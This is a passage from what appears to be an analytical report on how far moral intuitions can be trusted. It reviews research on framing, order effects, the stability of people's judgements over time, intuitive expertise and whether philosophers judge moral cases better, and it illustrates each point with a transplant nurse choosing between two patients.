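Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of moral framing effect on the same people. They argue that comparisons between groups cannot accurately estimate how far framing affects people, and they conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. This conclusion is narrower than Sinnott-Armstrong's original argument, which was meant to cast doubt on moral intuitions in general. One weakness of the design is that people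 who recognise a case may repeat their earlier answer to look consistent, which would make their judgements seem more stable than they are.

People can also reverse their ranking of two acts when they are asked in a different way. Sager's *Moral preference reversals* reports six experiments with 719 participants in total. When people rated acts one at a time, they thought it worse to kill one person directly and save many others than to kill one person indirectly and save only a few. When they saw the two acts side by side, they judged the indirect killing worse. This fits Kahneman's remark that people see things differently when they can compare. Neither answer is clearly a mistake, because someone who gives an act 6 out of 10 on its own may be comparing it with other direct killings, while someone who sees both acts is comparing them with each other. The nurse could easily rate Mr Hale's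 claim as stronger when she considers each patient separately and Mrs Osei's as stronger when she has both files open.

### Strength of conviction

Demaree-Cotton thinks that framing experiments exaggerate how easily moral judgements change, because researchers choose unusual cases that leave people unsure. In studies outside ethics, psychologists have found that framing effects shrink or vanish when people already hold strong views, as many do about abortion, or when the matter concerns them personally.

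Some moral cases support this too. In one experiment, 94% of participants thought it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one if they read that case first, and 78% did if they had just read about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Opinion about pushing the man hardly moved, at 46% and 48%. This does not quite show that agreement protects a verdict, since participants were almost evenly split about the footbridge, though each may have been quite sure. Demaree-Cotton says that her expectation about ordinary moral questions still needs testing.

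Framing can also weaken or strengthen a conviction without reversing it. Experiments that count only verdicts miss this, which matters if the hospital acts on how strong the nurse's unease is. Suppose it holds a decision for a second look whenever she rates her unease at 7 out of 10 or above. If a different description lowers her rating from 8 to 6, her verdict is the same, but the decision is no longer held.

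### Asking again a week later

Besides wording and order, unidentified influences may also change the nurse's judgement. The simplest way to find out whether they do is to ask her the same question again.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren describes a study he ran with Sinnott-Armstrong. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five people, and asked them to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether that person should do it. Six to eight days later, the same people rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters renamed to make the dilemmas harder to remember.

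The test-retest correlation was .66. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, typically by about two points. About 14% crossed the middle of the scale, which means the person switched between thinking the sacrifice should go ahead and thinking it should not. If each dilemma has one right answer, one of the two verdicts in each reversal was wrong, so at least 7% of all the verdicts were wrong.

Some of these people might have changed their verdicts because they had thought the matter over, which would be a good reason. To check for this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the participants back for a third session. If people had found better reasons, their new opinions should have lasted. Instead, those who had changed once were more likely to change again. Only about 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their minds, and these people accounted for less than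 a fifth of the revisions. People do not always know why they change their minds, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but it makes random variation the likelier explanation for most of the changes.

Judgements about killing dilemmas were not unusually unstable either. The correlation Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for them did not stand out from those for other moral tests, including questionnaires about general moral statements.

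### The ceiling that random error sets

If the changes are random, the correlation of .66 limits how accurate a single rating can be. Each rating can be treated as the sum of a stable part and a random error. The stable part is the average rating the person would give if she could answer many times without remembering her earlier answers. The error is unrelated to the stable part, to the correct answer or to the error on any other day.

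Two ratings of the same case then have only the stable part in common. A test-retest correlation of .66 means that the stable part accounts for 66% of the variance, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. The correlation between a single rating and its stable part is the square root of that share:

√.66 ≈ .81

So even if the stable part matched the correct answers perfectly, single ratings would correlate with the correct answers at only .81. If the stable part is distorted, the correlation is lower. For instance, if the stable part correlated with the correct answers at .70, single ratings would correlate with them at .81 × .70, or about .57.

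For this correlation, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared people with one another on the same dilemma. The ceiling of .81 applies directly if the correct answer can differ from person to person, as it can on the view that a verdict is correct when it matches what the person would accept after careful reflection. If a dilemma has the same right answer for everyone, that answer doesn't vary, so people's ratings can't correlate with it. To find the nurse's ceiling in that case, the hospital would need to have her rate many cases twice, correlate the two sets of ratings and take the square root. Her ceiling might be higher or lower than .81.

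The ceiling also applies only to a single rating. If errors on different days are independent, the average of two ratings has a ceiling of about .89, so asking the nurse again on another day would be a simple improvement. It would not reduce a lasting bias, such as her fondness for Mrs Osei, because that is part of the stable component. Some of the variation may come from the rating scale, since a person who answers 5 one week and 6 the next may have held the same view both times.

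### Repeated choices between kidney patients

The most relevant evidence for the transplant unit comes from studies in which people repeatedly chose between kidney patients. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two such studies, with 30 and 82 participants recruited online. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. In each session they saw 60 pairs of patients and chose who in each pair should get the only kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients swapped left to right and their features listed in a new order.

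Boerstler and colleagues designed three of the six pairs to be easy. In one easy pair from the larger study, Patient A would gain 20 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years. Patient B would gain five years, had no dependents and had waited three years. Participants chose Patient A 99.2% of the time.

The other three were meant to divide people. In one, Patient A would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. After the transplant, A would be able to work 20 hours a week and B 40. Participants chose A 53% of the time and B 47%.

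For each repeated pair of patients, Boerstler and colleagues calculated how often a participant made their more common choice. Someone choosing at random would score a little over 50%. In the larger study, the average was over 99% for the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% for the controversial ones. Across both studies, participants departed from their usual choice on controversial pairs about 10% to 18% of the time.

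These figures measure how often participants departed from their usual choice, so they aren't directly comparable to the 14% of dilemma ratings that crossed the middle of the scale, which reflects a change between two answers. Someone who picks Patient A 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen days more than 14% of the time, because either day could be the exception. Given how much the participants varied, two answers to the same controversial pair would differ roughly one time in five.

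Carelessness is a poor explanation for the instability. Boerstler and colleagues excluded every session in which a participant failed an attention check. In the larger study, a message also told participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back, which they did in fewer than 2% of the repeated trials. Instability was associated with longer response times and, more clearly, with how difficult people found the choice. The judgements were quick, with half of the answers coming within about seven seconds even on the hard pairs, but it is unknown how much conscious reasoning went into them.

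A person who reverses herself within a single session has probably not revised her moral outlook in between. The larger study therefore included each repeated pair twice per session, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) did the same over five sessions, using kidney pairs that involved different numbers of trade-offs. If people reverse themselves as often within a session as between sessions, noise alone could explain the reversals. More frequent reversals between sessions would suggest that people's views, or their ways of weighing the features, had changed. Boerstler and colleagues found some evidence of such changes, because statistical models they fitted to one session's answers made significantly different predictions from models fitted to another's.

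Disagreement between people was a bigger source of possible error than people changing their own answers. In the pair that split 53% to 47%, at least 47% of the answers were wrong if one patient had the stronger claim. The disease problem gave the same figure, although here the wording stayed the same.

### Whether these judgements are guesses

About 2% of people's verdicts on the easy kidney pairs would reverse on a second asking, and about 20% on the hard ones, compared with about half if people answered at random. People therefore do not arrive at their answers by anything like a coin toss. Their verdicts in hard cases could still be little more accurate than coin tosses, because judges who each answer fairly consistently can disagree with one another so much that nearly half of their verdicts are wrong.

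Reversals are concentrated in hard cases, so if the nurse ranks a pair of patients one way on Tuesday and the other way on Thursday, the hospital learns that the pair deserves a closer look, or that the two claims may be about equal. The hospital can also give her both the survival rate and the failure rate, so that she doesn't see only one wording, and change the order in which patients appear. Her verdicts would then vary less for reasons unrelated to the patients.

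How unstable the nurse's judgements are to begin with is still unknown. The participants in these studies were mostly students or paid survey respondents, and they judged imaginary patients from a few lines of text. The nurse has known Mr Hale and Mrs Osei for a month, so she has more to go on than five numbers. She will also have to face whichever patient loses, which may well make her more careful and her verdicts steadier.

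Real cases also expose her to more influences at once. If three irrelevant features of a situation each had an independent 20% chance of determining her verdict, at least one would do so about 49% of the time. Demaree-Cotton replies to this objection that nobody had tested whether framing effects combine in that way. McDonald and colleagues still listed it as an open question seven years later. On a ward, tiredness, a difficult relative or her previous case could all affect her judgement, and a survey about imaginary patients would not measure any of these effects.

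## Checking whether experience could have trained the intuition

Consistency tests can show that the nurse is sometimes wrong, but not how often she is right. Even with no correct answers to compare hers with, the hospital can still ask whether she has had a chance to become good at this kind of judgement.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out what such a chance requires. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which quick judgements went wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying people who decide well under pressure. They report that they expected to disagree and mostly didn't. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. A nurse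 who sees that a baby is ill is doing much the same thing as a small child who sees that an animal is a dog.

If this is right, intuition can become skilled only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning things a person could in principle identify that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

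Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn which bets pay in the long run. Public information offers no such cues for predicting the price of a single company's stock, because the price would already reflect them. Kahneman and Klein therefore think that traders cannot develop real skill at such predictions, though a lucky trader may believe he has.

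### How fire commanders decide

Klein and two colleagues studied fire commanders in the 1980s to find out how they made good decisions with no time to compare alternatives. Most commanders came up with only one option, though the researchers had expected each to consider two. Klein described what the commanders did with that option as a recognition-primed decision, which has five steps.

1. The commander recognises the fire as similar to others, using patterns he has built up over more than ten years of real and imagined fires.
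2. A plausible course of action comes to mind.
3. He runs through it in his imagination to see whether it would work in this building.
4. If it would, he goes ahead. If it has a flaw, he tries to change it.
5. If he cannot easily fix it, he turns to the next most plausible action and repeats the process.

Only the first two steps are intuition in Haidt's sense. The third is deliberate, so the commander checks his first idea before acting on it, even in a favourite example of people who trust intuition.

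Researchers in Klein's tradition seldom measure experts' accuracy. They usually identify experts by reputation among colleagues, supported by evidence of good results. That is reasonable for fire commanders, since everyone can see how far a fire has spread. A hospital could also choose its wisest nurse by reputation, but on questions of fairness it would have no comparable visible result to check that reputation against.

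### What the neonatal nurses had noticed

Other nurses have shown skill like that of the nurse who saw that a premature baby "just looked funny." Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first tell the researchers how they did it.

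Crandall and Getchell-Reiter then interviewed the nurses about specific incidents, a method that helps researchers identify the cues someone used even if she cannot explain her judgement. They found a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on what she knew about adults could have been misled. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and wrote a programme to teach new nurses the early signs. Hospitals have used it widely.

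Kahneman and Klein do not report how often the nurses were right or how many false alarms they raised. Those figures matter because a nurse who suspected every baby would also anticipate every positive test. The agreement between two hospitals at least makes it unlikely that the cues were just beliefs passed around one ward.

The transplant hospital could interview its own nurse in the same way, asking her to go back over the month with Mr Hale and say when her unease began and what was happening at the time. She might remember that he changed the subject whenever his daughter mentioned the operation, and the surgeon could then talk to him alone. It would also be useful to know if she instead remembered only that Mrs Osei was good company.

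### When practice teaches the wrong thing

Even quick, clear feedback can mislead people. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where people tend to learn wrong intuitions "wicked". His example is an early twentieth-century doctor who had intuitions about which patients would soon develop typhoid. The doctor checked his intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Each new case would have made him more confident in his intuitions.

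A transplant nurse faces a milder version of the problem. Suppose 90% of recipients do well, whichever of two patients gets the kidney. If she chose by tossing a coin, she would see her choices succeed nine times out of ten. Since she would never see how the other patient would have done with the kidney, years of grateful recipients could persuade her that she was good at choosing between candidates.

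The nurse's confidence is a poor guide to whether experience has trained her intuition. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein say that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. If three colleagues repeat the same rumour about Mr Hale, the nurse may feel more certain although she has learned nothing new. Before the hospital gives extra weight to unease that she rates at 7 out of 10, it should check whether the cases she rates at 7 turn out to involve errors more often than those she rates at 3.

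Skill at one part of a job also doesn't necessarily extend to the rest. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who listed occupations in which he found expertise and others in which experienced people performed poorly. Court judges were on the second list. Nurses and physicians were on both, because they were expert at some of their tasks and not at others. Twenty years of nursing is therefore not enough reason to trust a nurse's verdict without knowing whether she is skilled at that kind of judgment.

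Kahneman and Klein still disagree about how often professionals' intuitions lack skill. In his introduction to an Edge interview with Klein, Kahneman wrote that Klein was "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition". In the interview, Klein defended intuition as the product of experience but added that he would not want to fly with a pilot who had forgotten the checklist.

### The feedback a moral judge gets

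Judgments about fires and infections can be checked against facts. Some psychologists think people can acquire moral skill in a similar way, even if moral judgments can't be checked like this. Lacewing's *Expert moral intuition and its development* describes Darcia Narvaez's view that a child at first finds it hard to see what a social situation requires. With many examples, chances to practise and constant feedback, she begins to notice what matters and to respond without working through rules. This seems plausible for a child who grabs a toy and sees her friend burst into tears.

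The feedback that adults get is harder to interpret. People who see that they have hurt someone have good evidence of harm, but a patient may also weep at news that the nurse was right to give him. Blame depends on who finds out and who is in a position to complain. Thanks come mostly from people who gained. If the nurse had the order changed, Mrs Osei might thank her for years, while Mr Hale might never learn that he had been first. Regret often comes late and depends partly on luck. If Mr Hale died the following week, the nurse might regret a decision that was sound given what she knew.

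People who make moral judgments therefore get plenty of feedback, but much of it is about how others reacted, and it is better evidence about harm than about fairness. Repetition can also strengthen a bad habit. Lacewing cites research showing that aggressive people are more likely to notice and remember hostile cues. Someone who expects hostility will find plenty of it, so experience will seem to confirm the expectation.

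### Intuition as continual learning

The philosopher Peter Railton is more hopeful about what people learn from all this. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) argued that the emotional system learns flexibly and keeps updating a person's sense of how good or bad her options are. This challenged the view that moral intuitions are automatic reactions to a stimulus. One of his examples is a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. Her evidence is strong, but she increasingly feels that she is losing the jury, so she drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling went against her habits and drew on years of experience that she could not have put into words at the time.

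Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, explains how such learning might work. People constantly form expectations, often without noticing, and revise them when events turn out differently. They also learn by simulating things that have not happened. Some of his evidence comes from rats. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, the brain activity that represented its route recurs, along with patterns for directions it never travelled and short cuts it never took. Railton thinks people similarly imagine what an act would be like for those it affects, and so can learn that it is cruel without anyone punishing them for it. Sitting with patients who had been passed over could have taught the nurse what that is like.

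The rats show that learning from experience can go well beyond storing habits. They are weaker evidence for moral learning, because a rat can later test an imagined short cut by running down it to see whether there is food at the end.

Allman and Woodward give a related account of what happens in the brain. Complex moral dilemmas activate areas including the amygdala and the orbitofrontal, insular and anterior cingulate cortices. These areas also contribute to guilt, embarrassment and resentment at unfair treatment, and to recognising other people's emotions. The three cortical areas also help people sense the state of their own bodies. Allman and Woodward conclude that moral intuition comes from the general ability to work out what other people feel and how they will behave, rather than from a separate moral faculty. They think people exercise this ability partly by reproducing other people's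 feelings in themselves.

They use a gambling experiment to show that emotion can carry information someone has learned but cannot yet state. Players draw cards from several decks. Some decks contain large wins but lose money overall, while others make money overall. Most players start to avoid the losing decks well before they can say why, and their skin shows signs of stress about those decks before they have consciously decided to avoid them. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex do not show these signs and keep drawing from the losing decks, sometimes even after they realise they are losing money.

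The players' feeling in the experiment depended on what they had learned from wins and losses they could count. Allman and Woodward also judge moral intuitions by the experience behind them. They would take John McCain's intuitions about torture more seriously than Dick Cheney's, because McCain had been tortured. By the same reasoning, someone who has waited years for a kidney may have better intuitions about waiting than anyone on the transplant committee, though not necessarily about how to weigh waiting against years of life.

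### Learning what the group approves of

In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene replies to Railton that even a very sophisticated learning system can learn the wrong lesson. He says a good intuition requires good data and a good trainer. Good data are past cases that resemble the ones the person must now judge. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean, but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. A good trainer is any source of feedback that rewards what the learner ought to value. In moral life the trainer is often the learner's own group, which rewards people for agreeing with it.

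Suppose the nurse's colleagues approve of the right choice in 80% of cases and the wrong one in the other 20%. If she learns to predict their approval perfectly and always follows it, she will be right 80% of the time. More practice will not raise that figure, and whenever she shares one of their mistakes, they will tell her she did well.

Greene thinks that intuitions are fairly good at restraining selfishness within a group, where most people have learned not to hit, steal or break promises. He expects them to do much worse in disputes between groups. To show why, he changes the story of the lawyer. This time the prosecutor has even better intuitions about the jury than she does, and he uses them to play subtly on the jurors' racial fears. They convict an innocent man.

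Railton answers that moral learning can be largely independent of a community's norms, because a learner who can imagine an act from the victim's side gets feedback that the group does not control. He also lists features of a moral point of view that rival theories share. It is impartial, general and consistent, does not appeal to special authority, guides thought and action, and takes account of harm and benefit to everyone affected. Someone who comes to care about these things can notice when her own group treats similar cases differently.

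His example of such learning is the rapid change in American attitudes to same-sex marriage. As more gay people came out, others found that they already had gay friends, colleagues and relatives, and their feelings changed. Greene accepts the example but thinks it may be unusual. Parents who are hostile to gay people can discover that their child is gay, but a white couple with strong racial prejudices will not unexpectedly discover that their child is Black. He adds that if moral differences between cultures are not genetic, people must have learned them, so the same kind of learning that removes prejudice must often have produced it.

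Whether experience can train the intuition seems to depend largely on contact with the people being judged. A nurse who spends a month with patients from many backgrounds can learn that her colleagues are wrong about some of them. A committee that reads only files doesn't have that chance, and neither does the nurse when she judges people on the waiting list whom she has never met. Railton grants that people's empathic responses will be biased if their experience is biased, and Greene describes their disagreement as one of emphasis.

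### Distrusting reactions to unfamiliar problems

The second part of Greene's argument is about data rather than trainers. He names Peter Singer as another critic who regards moral intuitions as fast and inflexible and suspects that evolution has biased them. One of Singer's examples, which Allman and Woodward discuss, illustrates the critics' view. Most people think it very wrong to let a nearby child drown to save a $500 suit, but not wrong to keep $500 that would save a child from starving overseas. Singer uses the first reaction to argue against the second. People have long had to deal with nearby emergencies, but only recently with ones on another continent, so their reactions might differ in this way even if distance made no moral difference.

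Greene explains the inflexibility with a distinction from computer science. A model-based learner predicts what each action will lead to and chooses based on those results. A model-free learner attaches a good or bad feeling directly to an action, based on how it turned out before. In one kind of experiment, researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it is full, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions, the rat keeps pressing because the action still feels right, even though it no longer wants the food.

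Applied to moral judgement, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many quick moral reactions attach to kinds of act, because of how such acts usually turned out in the past.
2. A reaction of this sort is reliable only if the present case resembles the past ones.
3. Unfamiliar moral problems do not resemble them closely enough.
4. So people should not rely on these reactions to unfamiliar problems, and should think explicitly about what each option would lead to.

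Greene's main example is pushing the bystander in front of the runaway train. In ordinary life, violence against an innocent person nearly always has terrible results, and people rightly learn to recoil from it. In the thought experiment, violence has the best possible result, but the horror remains, just as the urge to press the lever did. Greene once suggested that this horror was an innate response to harming someone up close. He now thinks that learning plays the dominant role, but that this does little to make the reaction trustworthy.

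Some of the science is open to dispute. In brain scans, Greene and colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people judged such sacrifices wrong than when they accepted them. Allman and Woodward suggest that people use emotional processing whenever a problem is complex and no simple rule settles it, whichever verdict they reach. They cite a study of patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobes involved in emotion. These patients were more willing than other people to sacrifice one person for several in hard dilemmas, but judged like everyone else in simpler ones. Allman and Woodward present their reading as compatible with Greene's. They also predict that a utilitarian who thought carefully about motives and dignity would show the same brain activity, but this is a conjecture. A scan can at most identify the process behind a verdict, and whether that process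 is reliable depends on what trained it.

Lacewing raises the broader problem that many experiments on intuition and reasoning use contrived situations designed to separate the two, and so may exaggerate how separate they are in daily life. Greene also concedes that some moral intuitions may rest on an unconscious model of what leads to what, and so would not be blind habits like the rat's. He still expects them to be hard to adjust, just as a sentence that broke the old rules of grammar would sound wrong for a while even if the rules changed overnight to allow it.

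Even if the science is right, discrediting people's horror at pushing the man does not show that pushing him is right. That conclusion also depends on the premise that saving more lives is better, which critics say is just another intuition. Greene agrees that it is a basic evaluation but points out that it concerns results rather than a type of act, so it cannot misfire as a habit does. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the premise is true, and nobody has had feedback proving that results are all that matter.

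The horror may also be a response to risks that the thought experiment rules out. Allman and Woodward discuss Bernard Williams's story of Jim, who meets a captain about to kill twenty villagers. If Jim kills one, the captain will free the other nineteen, and if he refuses, the captain will kill them all. Williams stipulates that the captain will keep his word. A real Jim would have to wonder whether a man willing to murder twenty people keeps his promises, and whether he would soon do the same thing again. Jim's reluctance to kill could reflect such doubts before he has had time to spell them out.

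On artificial cases, however, Allman and Woodward largely agree with Greene. They see little value in intuitions about a story in which a terrorist will reveal where a bomb is only under torture, and officials are guaranteed never to misuse torture afterwards. No one has experience of torture with such a guarantee. For real decisions, they compare an intuition to an alarm bell, which prompts people to look harder but doesn't show what they will find. Raising an alarm demands less of the nurse than choosing the recipient. Kahneman and Klein say that genuine experts can often recognise when a situation is unlike those they know, so her sense that something is odd about a case may be worth hearing even when she hasn't been trained to resolve it.

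Reviewing a decision does not automatically correct a bad intuition. Greene warns that if people deliberate without knowing how their intuitions are likely to go wrong, the strongest reaction may dominate, however long they take. For example, the surgeon and the nurse could discuss Mrs Osei's good nature for an hour and end up more certain than before.

### Scoring three judgements

The table below applies Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill to particular judgements made by an experienced ward nurse. The scores are this report's own rough estimates. A score of 0 means the condition is almost entirely missing, 1 that it holds in part, and 2 that it holds well. The lowest score in each row matters more than the total, because a strength in one column cannot make up for a gap in another.

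| Judgement | Stable cues | Speed of feedback | Practice | Lowest score | What the feedback might teach instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to tell a patient bad news | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Soothing the patient by leaving things out |
| Whether a colleague is fair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Siding with friends |
| Which of two strangers should get an organ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Favouring the kind of patient colleagues like |

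When the nurse gives a patient bad news, she learns within seconds from his face, silences and questions whether he has understood and whether she is going too fast. She does this often, and she is still on the ward the next morning when he asks what she meant. A surgeon who gives the news and leaves after two minutes would score lower on feedback. The nurse's high scores apply only to how she tells him. Whether she may hold back part of the truth because he seems frightened is a separate moral question, and his relief would be poor evidence that she had answered it correctly.

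Suppose next that she suspects the ward manager of giving the worst shifts to people he dislikes. She has worked with colleagues for years and has some useful cues, such as who gets their holidays and who has to ask twice. But the manager may have reasons he cannot disclose, such as someone's illness. She may not learn of them for months, if ever, and meanwhile her friends will probably agree with her because they work the same shifts. The hospital could improve the feedback by publishing a count of night shifts every month.

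Ranking two strangers for an organ scores lowest. Their files contain stable cues to how long each would live with the organ, but no known cue shows whose claim is fairer when people disagree about the criteria, and no later event reveals it. She may have seen many rankings, so practice scores 1, but practice without feedback mostly makes a judgement quicker and more comfortable.

The hospital could raise the speed of feedback to 2 by having a panel study each pair of patients and tell her its verdict the next day. After a few hundred cases, she would probably be good at predicting that panel's verdicts, but not necessarily another panel's.

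## Checking whether ethicists judge cases better than other people

The nurse gets little useful feedback on questions of fairness, so the hospital might give the review to someone with formal training in ethics, such as a professor of moral philosophy who has thought about similar cases for years. Most of the people in the experiments on wording and order had no such training. If training makes verdicts steadier, the hospital could learn little from those experiments about how well the professor would do.

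Philosophers call this argument the expertise defence. Its supporters often use an analogy, which Rini sets out in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*. Nobody distrusts mathematicians or physicists because ordinary people have poor judgement about those subjects, they say, so nobody should distrust moral philosophers because a change of wording sways ordinary people. Supporters mainly want to protect the use of intuitions as evidence in philosophy, but the argument matters just as much to a hospital choosing a reviewer.

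### What the defence predicts

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions* that the defence relies on two factual claims. Philosophers' intuitions must differ from other people's, and they must be better, meaning that irrelevant factors are less likely to influence them.

How much ethicists' judgments should differ from other people's depends on the kind of expertise ethicists have. *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (Horvath, 2022) distinguishes mastery from immunity. International chess masters have mastery. A typical one loses to an average club player in about one game in 176, so it hardly matters that masters are also prone to some order effects. Immunity is a more modest kind of expertise. Someone who has it gives much the same verdicts as everyone else, but irrelevant factors influence her less.

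Nobody has a list of correct answers to hard moral cases, so Horvath proposes a minimum test for mastery: experts' verdicts should differ greatly from lay people's. The test is reasonable for hard cases but unfair for easy ones, where experts and lay people can be expected to agree, just as a chess grandmaster and a beginner will both take an undefended queen.

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini thinks the debate has neglected another possibility. Philosophers might have intuitions as unsteady as anyone's but use them better, for instance by noticing which ones are suspect and leaving them out of their theories. To test this, researchers have to study how philosophers use their intuitions as well as the intuitions themselves.

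### Order effects on cases and principles

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and with people outside universities. Everyone read pairs of moral cases in one of two orders. One pair contrasted diverting a trolley (the switch case) with pushing a man into its path (the footbridge case). Other pairs concerned moral luck, such as a drunk driver who gets home safely and one who kills somebody, or the difference between doing harm and letting it happen.

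The order of the cases affected all three groups to a similar extent. Of the philosophers who read the footbridge case first, 73% gave the two trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54% of those who read the switch case first. People who had just condemned pushing the man tended to condemn flipping the switch too, but those who had just accepted flipping the switch still condemned pushing the man.

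Later in the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect, which many philosophers use to explain why the two cases differ. It holds that killing someone as a means to a good result is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers who had read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read the footbridge case first. When the order of the moral luck cases pushed in the same direction as the order of the trolley cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with a doctorate in philosophy who specialised in ethics or claimed competence in it, the figures were 62% and 29%.

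People without philosophical training did not shift their answers about the doctrine in this way. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them saw no connection between the principle and cases they had read much earlier. The philosophers probably did see the connection, and chose a principle to fit verdicts that the order of the cases had influenced. He concludes that philosophers here use their skill more to find principles that justify a verdict afterwards than to apply principles consistently.

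If he is right, a philosopher could be a worse reviewer than the nurse in one respect. The nurse admits that she cannot explain her unease, so the surgeon knows to be careful. A philosopher might defend an equally arbitrary reaction with a respected principle, and the surgeon could not tell that the philosopher would have chosen another principle after opening the files in a different order.

Rini emphasises that the order affected only some philosophers. She treats the difference between the two orders as the share affected, which gives 42% for the doctrine of double effect and 34% among ethics specialists. But a difference between groups gives only a minimum, as in the used-car experiment, so the true shares could be higher.

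### Testing the specialists again

Rini also found the results puzzling. Most moral philosophers have taught or written about the trolley cases, so they should be able to remember what they think and repeat it. She argues that the order of the cases should then have made no difference, even if philosophers' intuitions are no better than anyone else's. The philosophers whose answers did change with the order may have had no settled opinion, in which case the experiment recorded fleeting reactions that they would never have used in their work.

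In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested the expertise defence under conditions meant to favour it. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged the switch case and either the footbridge case or a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Participants then chose between a sure option and a gamble in two disasters modelled on the disease problem.

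Half of the participants were told to reflect before answering, by considering arguments on both sides and imagining how they would respond if someone described the case differently. They had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case before they could answer. Their median response times were 98 seconds for the first trolley case and 66 seconds for the second, roughly double those of the other participants.

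The order of the cases again affected judgments. Among philosophers and non-philosophers together, 45% of those who read the footbridge case first rated it the same as the switch case, compared with 24% of those who read the switch case first. With the trapdoor version, the figures were 70% and 46%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no reliable difference in the size of the effect between philosophers and the other participants.

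Wording had an even larger influence. In the first disaster the philosophers read about, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when they were described in terms of lives saved. Among the other academics, 83% and 43% did. If exactly one of the options is right, the gap between the wordings alone implies an error rate, averaged across the two wordings, of at least 23.5% for the philosophers and 20% for the others. The effect was slightly larger among the philosophers, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

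Participants who had to reflect rated the two trolley cases the same 39% of the time, compared with 54% for the others, so the instructions evidently affected their judgments. But the order of the cases influenced them just as much as the others. The disaster results were similar, even though the instructions had almost told participants what to watch for.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked philosophers about their expertise. About 20% claimed expertise on trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, and 13% claimed it on framing effects. Neither group showed smaller effects on the matters they claimed to know about, nor did philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 56% rated the trolley cases the same in one order and 26% in the other, a 30-point gap. For the remaining philosophers, the gap was 10 points. The difference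 between the gaps fell just short of statistical significance, so it does not show that specialists are worse. There was no hint of an advantage in any of these groups, but they were small enough that a modest one could have gone unnoticed.

The worrying result about principles did not replicate. 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading the switch case first, and 62% after reading it second. But only 66 of them had taken a version close to the original and were unfamiliar with earlier research on philosophers, too few for a fair comparison. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find that philosophers' views on a different principle, about harming someone face to face, varied with whether they had read about the footbridge or the trapdoor. The evidence that ethicists fit principles to arbitrary verdicts is therefore mixed, though there is much stronger evidence that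 order and wording affect the verdicts themselves.

### A result that did not hold up

Tobia and colleagues tested a different influence, actor-observer bias, which is the tendency to judge an act differently when you imagine doing it yourself than when you imagine someone else doing it. In their first experiment, 62 philosophers and 40 undergraduates read Bernard Williams's story of Jim and the villagers. Some read that the captain offered them the choice, and others that he offered it to Jim. In the second, Tobia and colleagues compared 49 philosophers' judgments of the switch case with those that Nadelhoffer and Feltz had collected from undergraduates in 2008.

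| Question and group | Agreed when they were the agent | Agreed when someone else was |
|---|---|---|
| Obliged to kill one villager: philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Obliged to kill one villager: undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Permissible to flip the switch: philosophers | 89% | 64% |
| Permissible to flip the switch: undergraduates | 65% | 90% |

Philosophers and other people both appeared to be biased, but in opposite directions. Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's but are not better.

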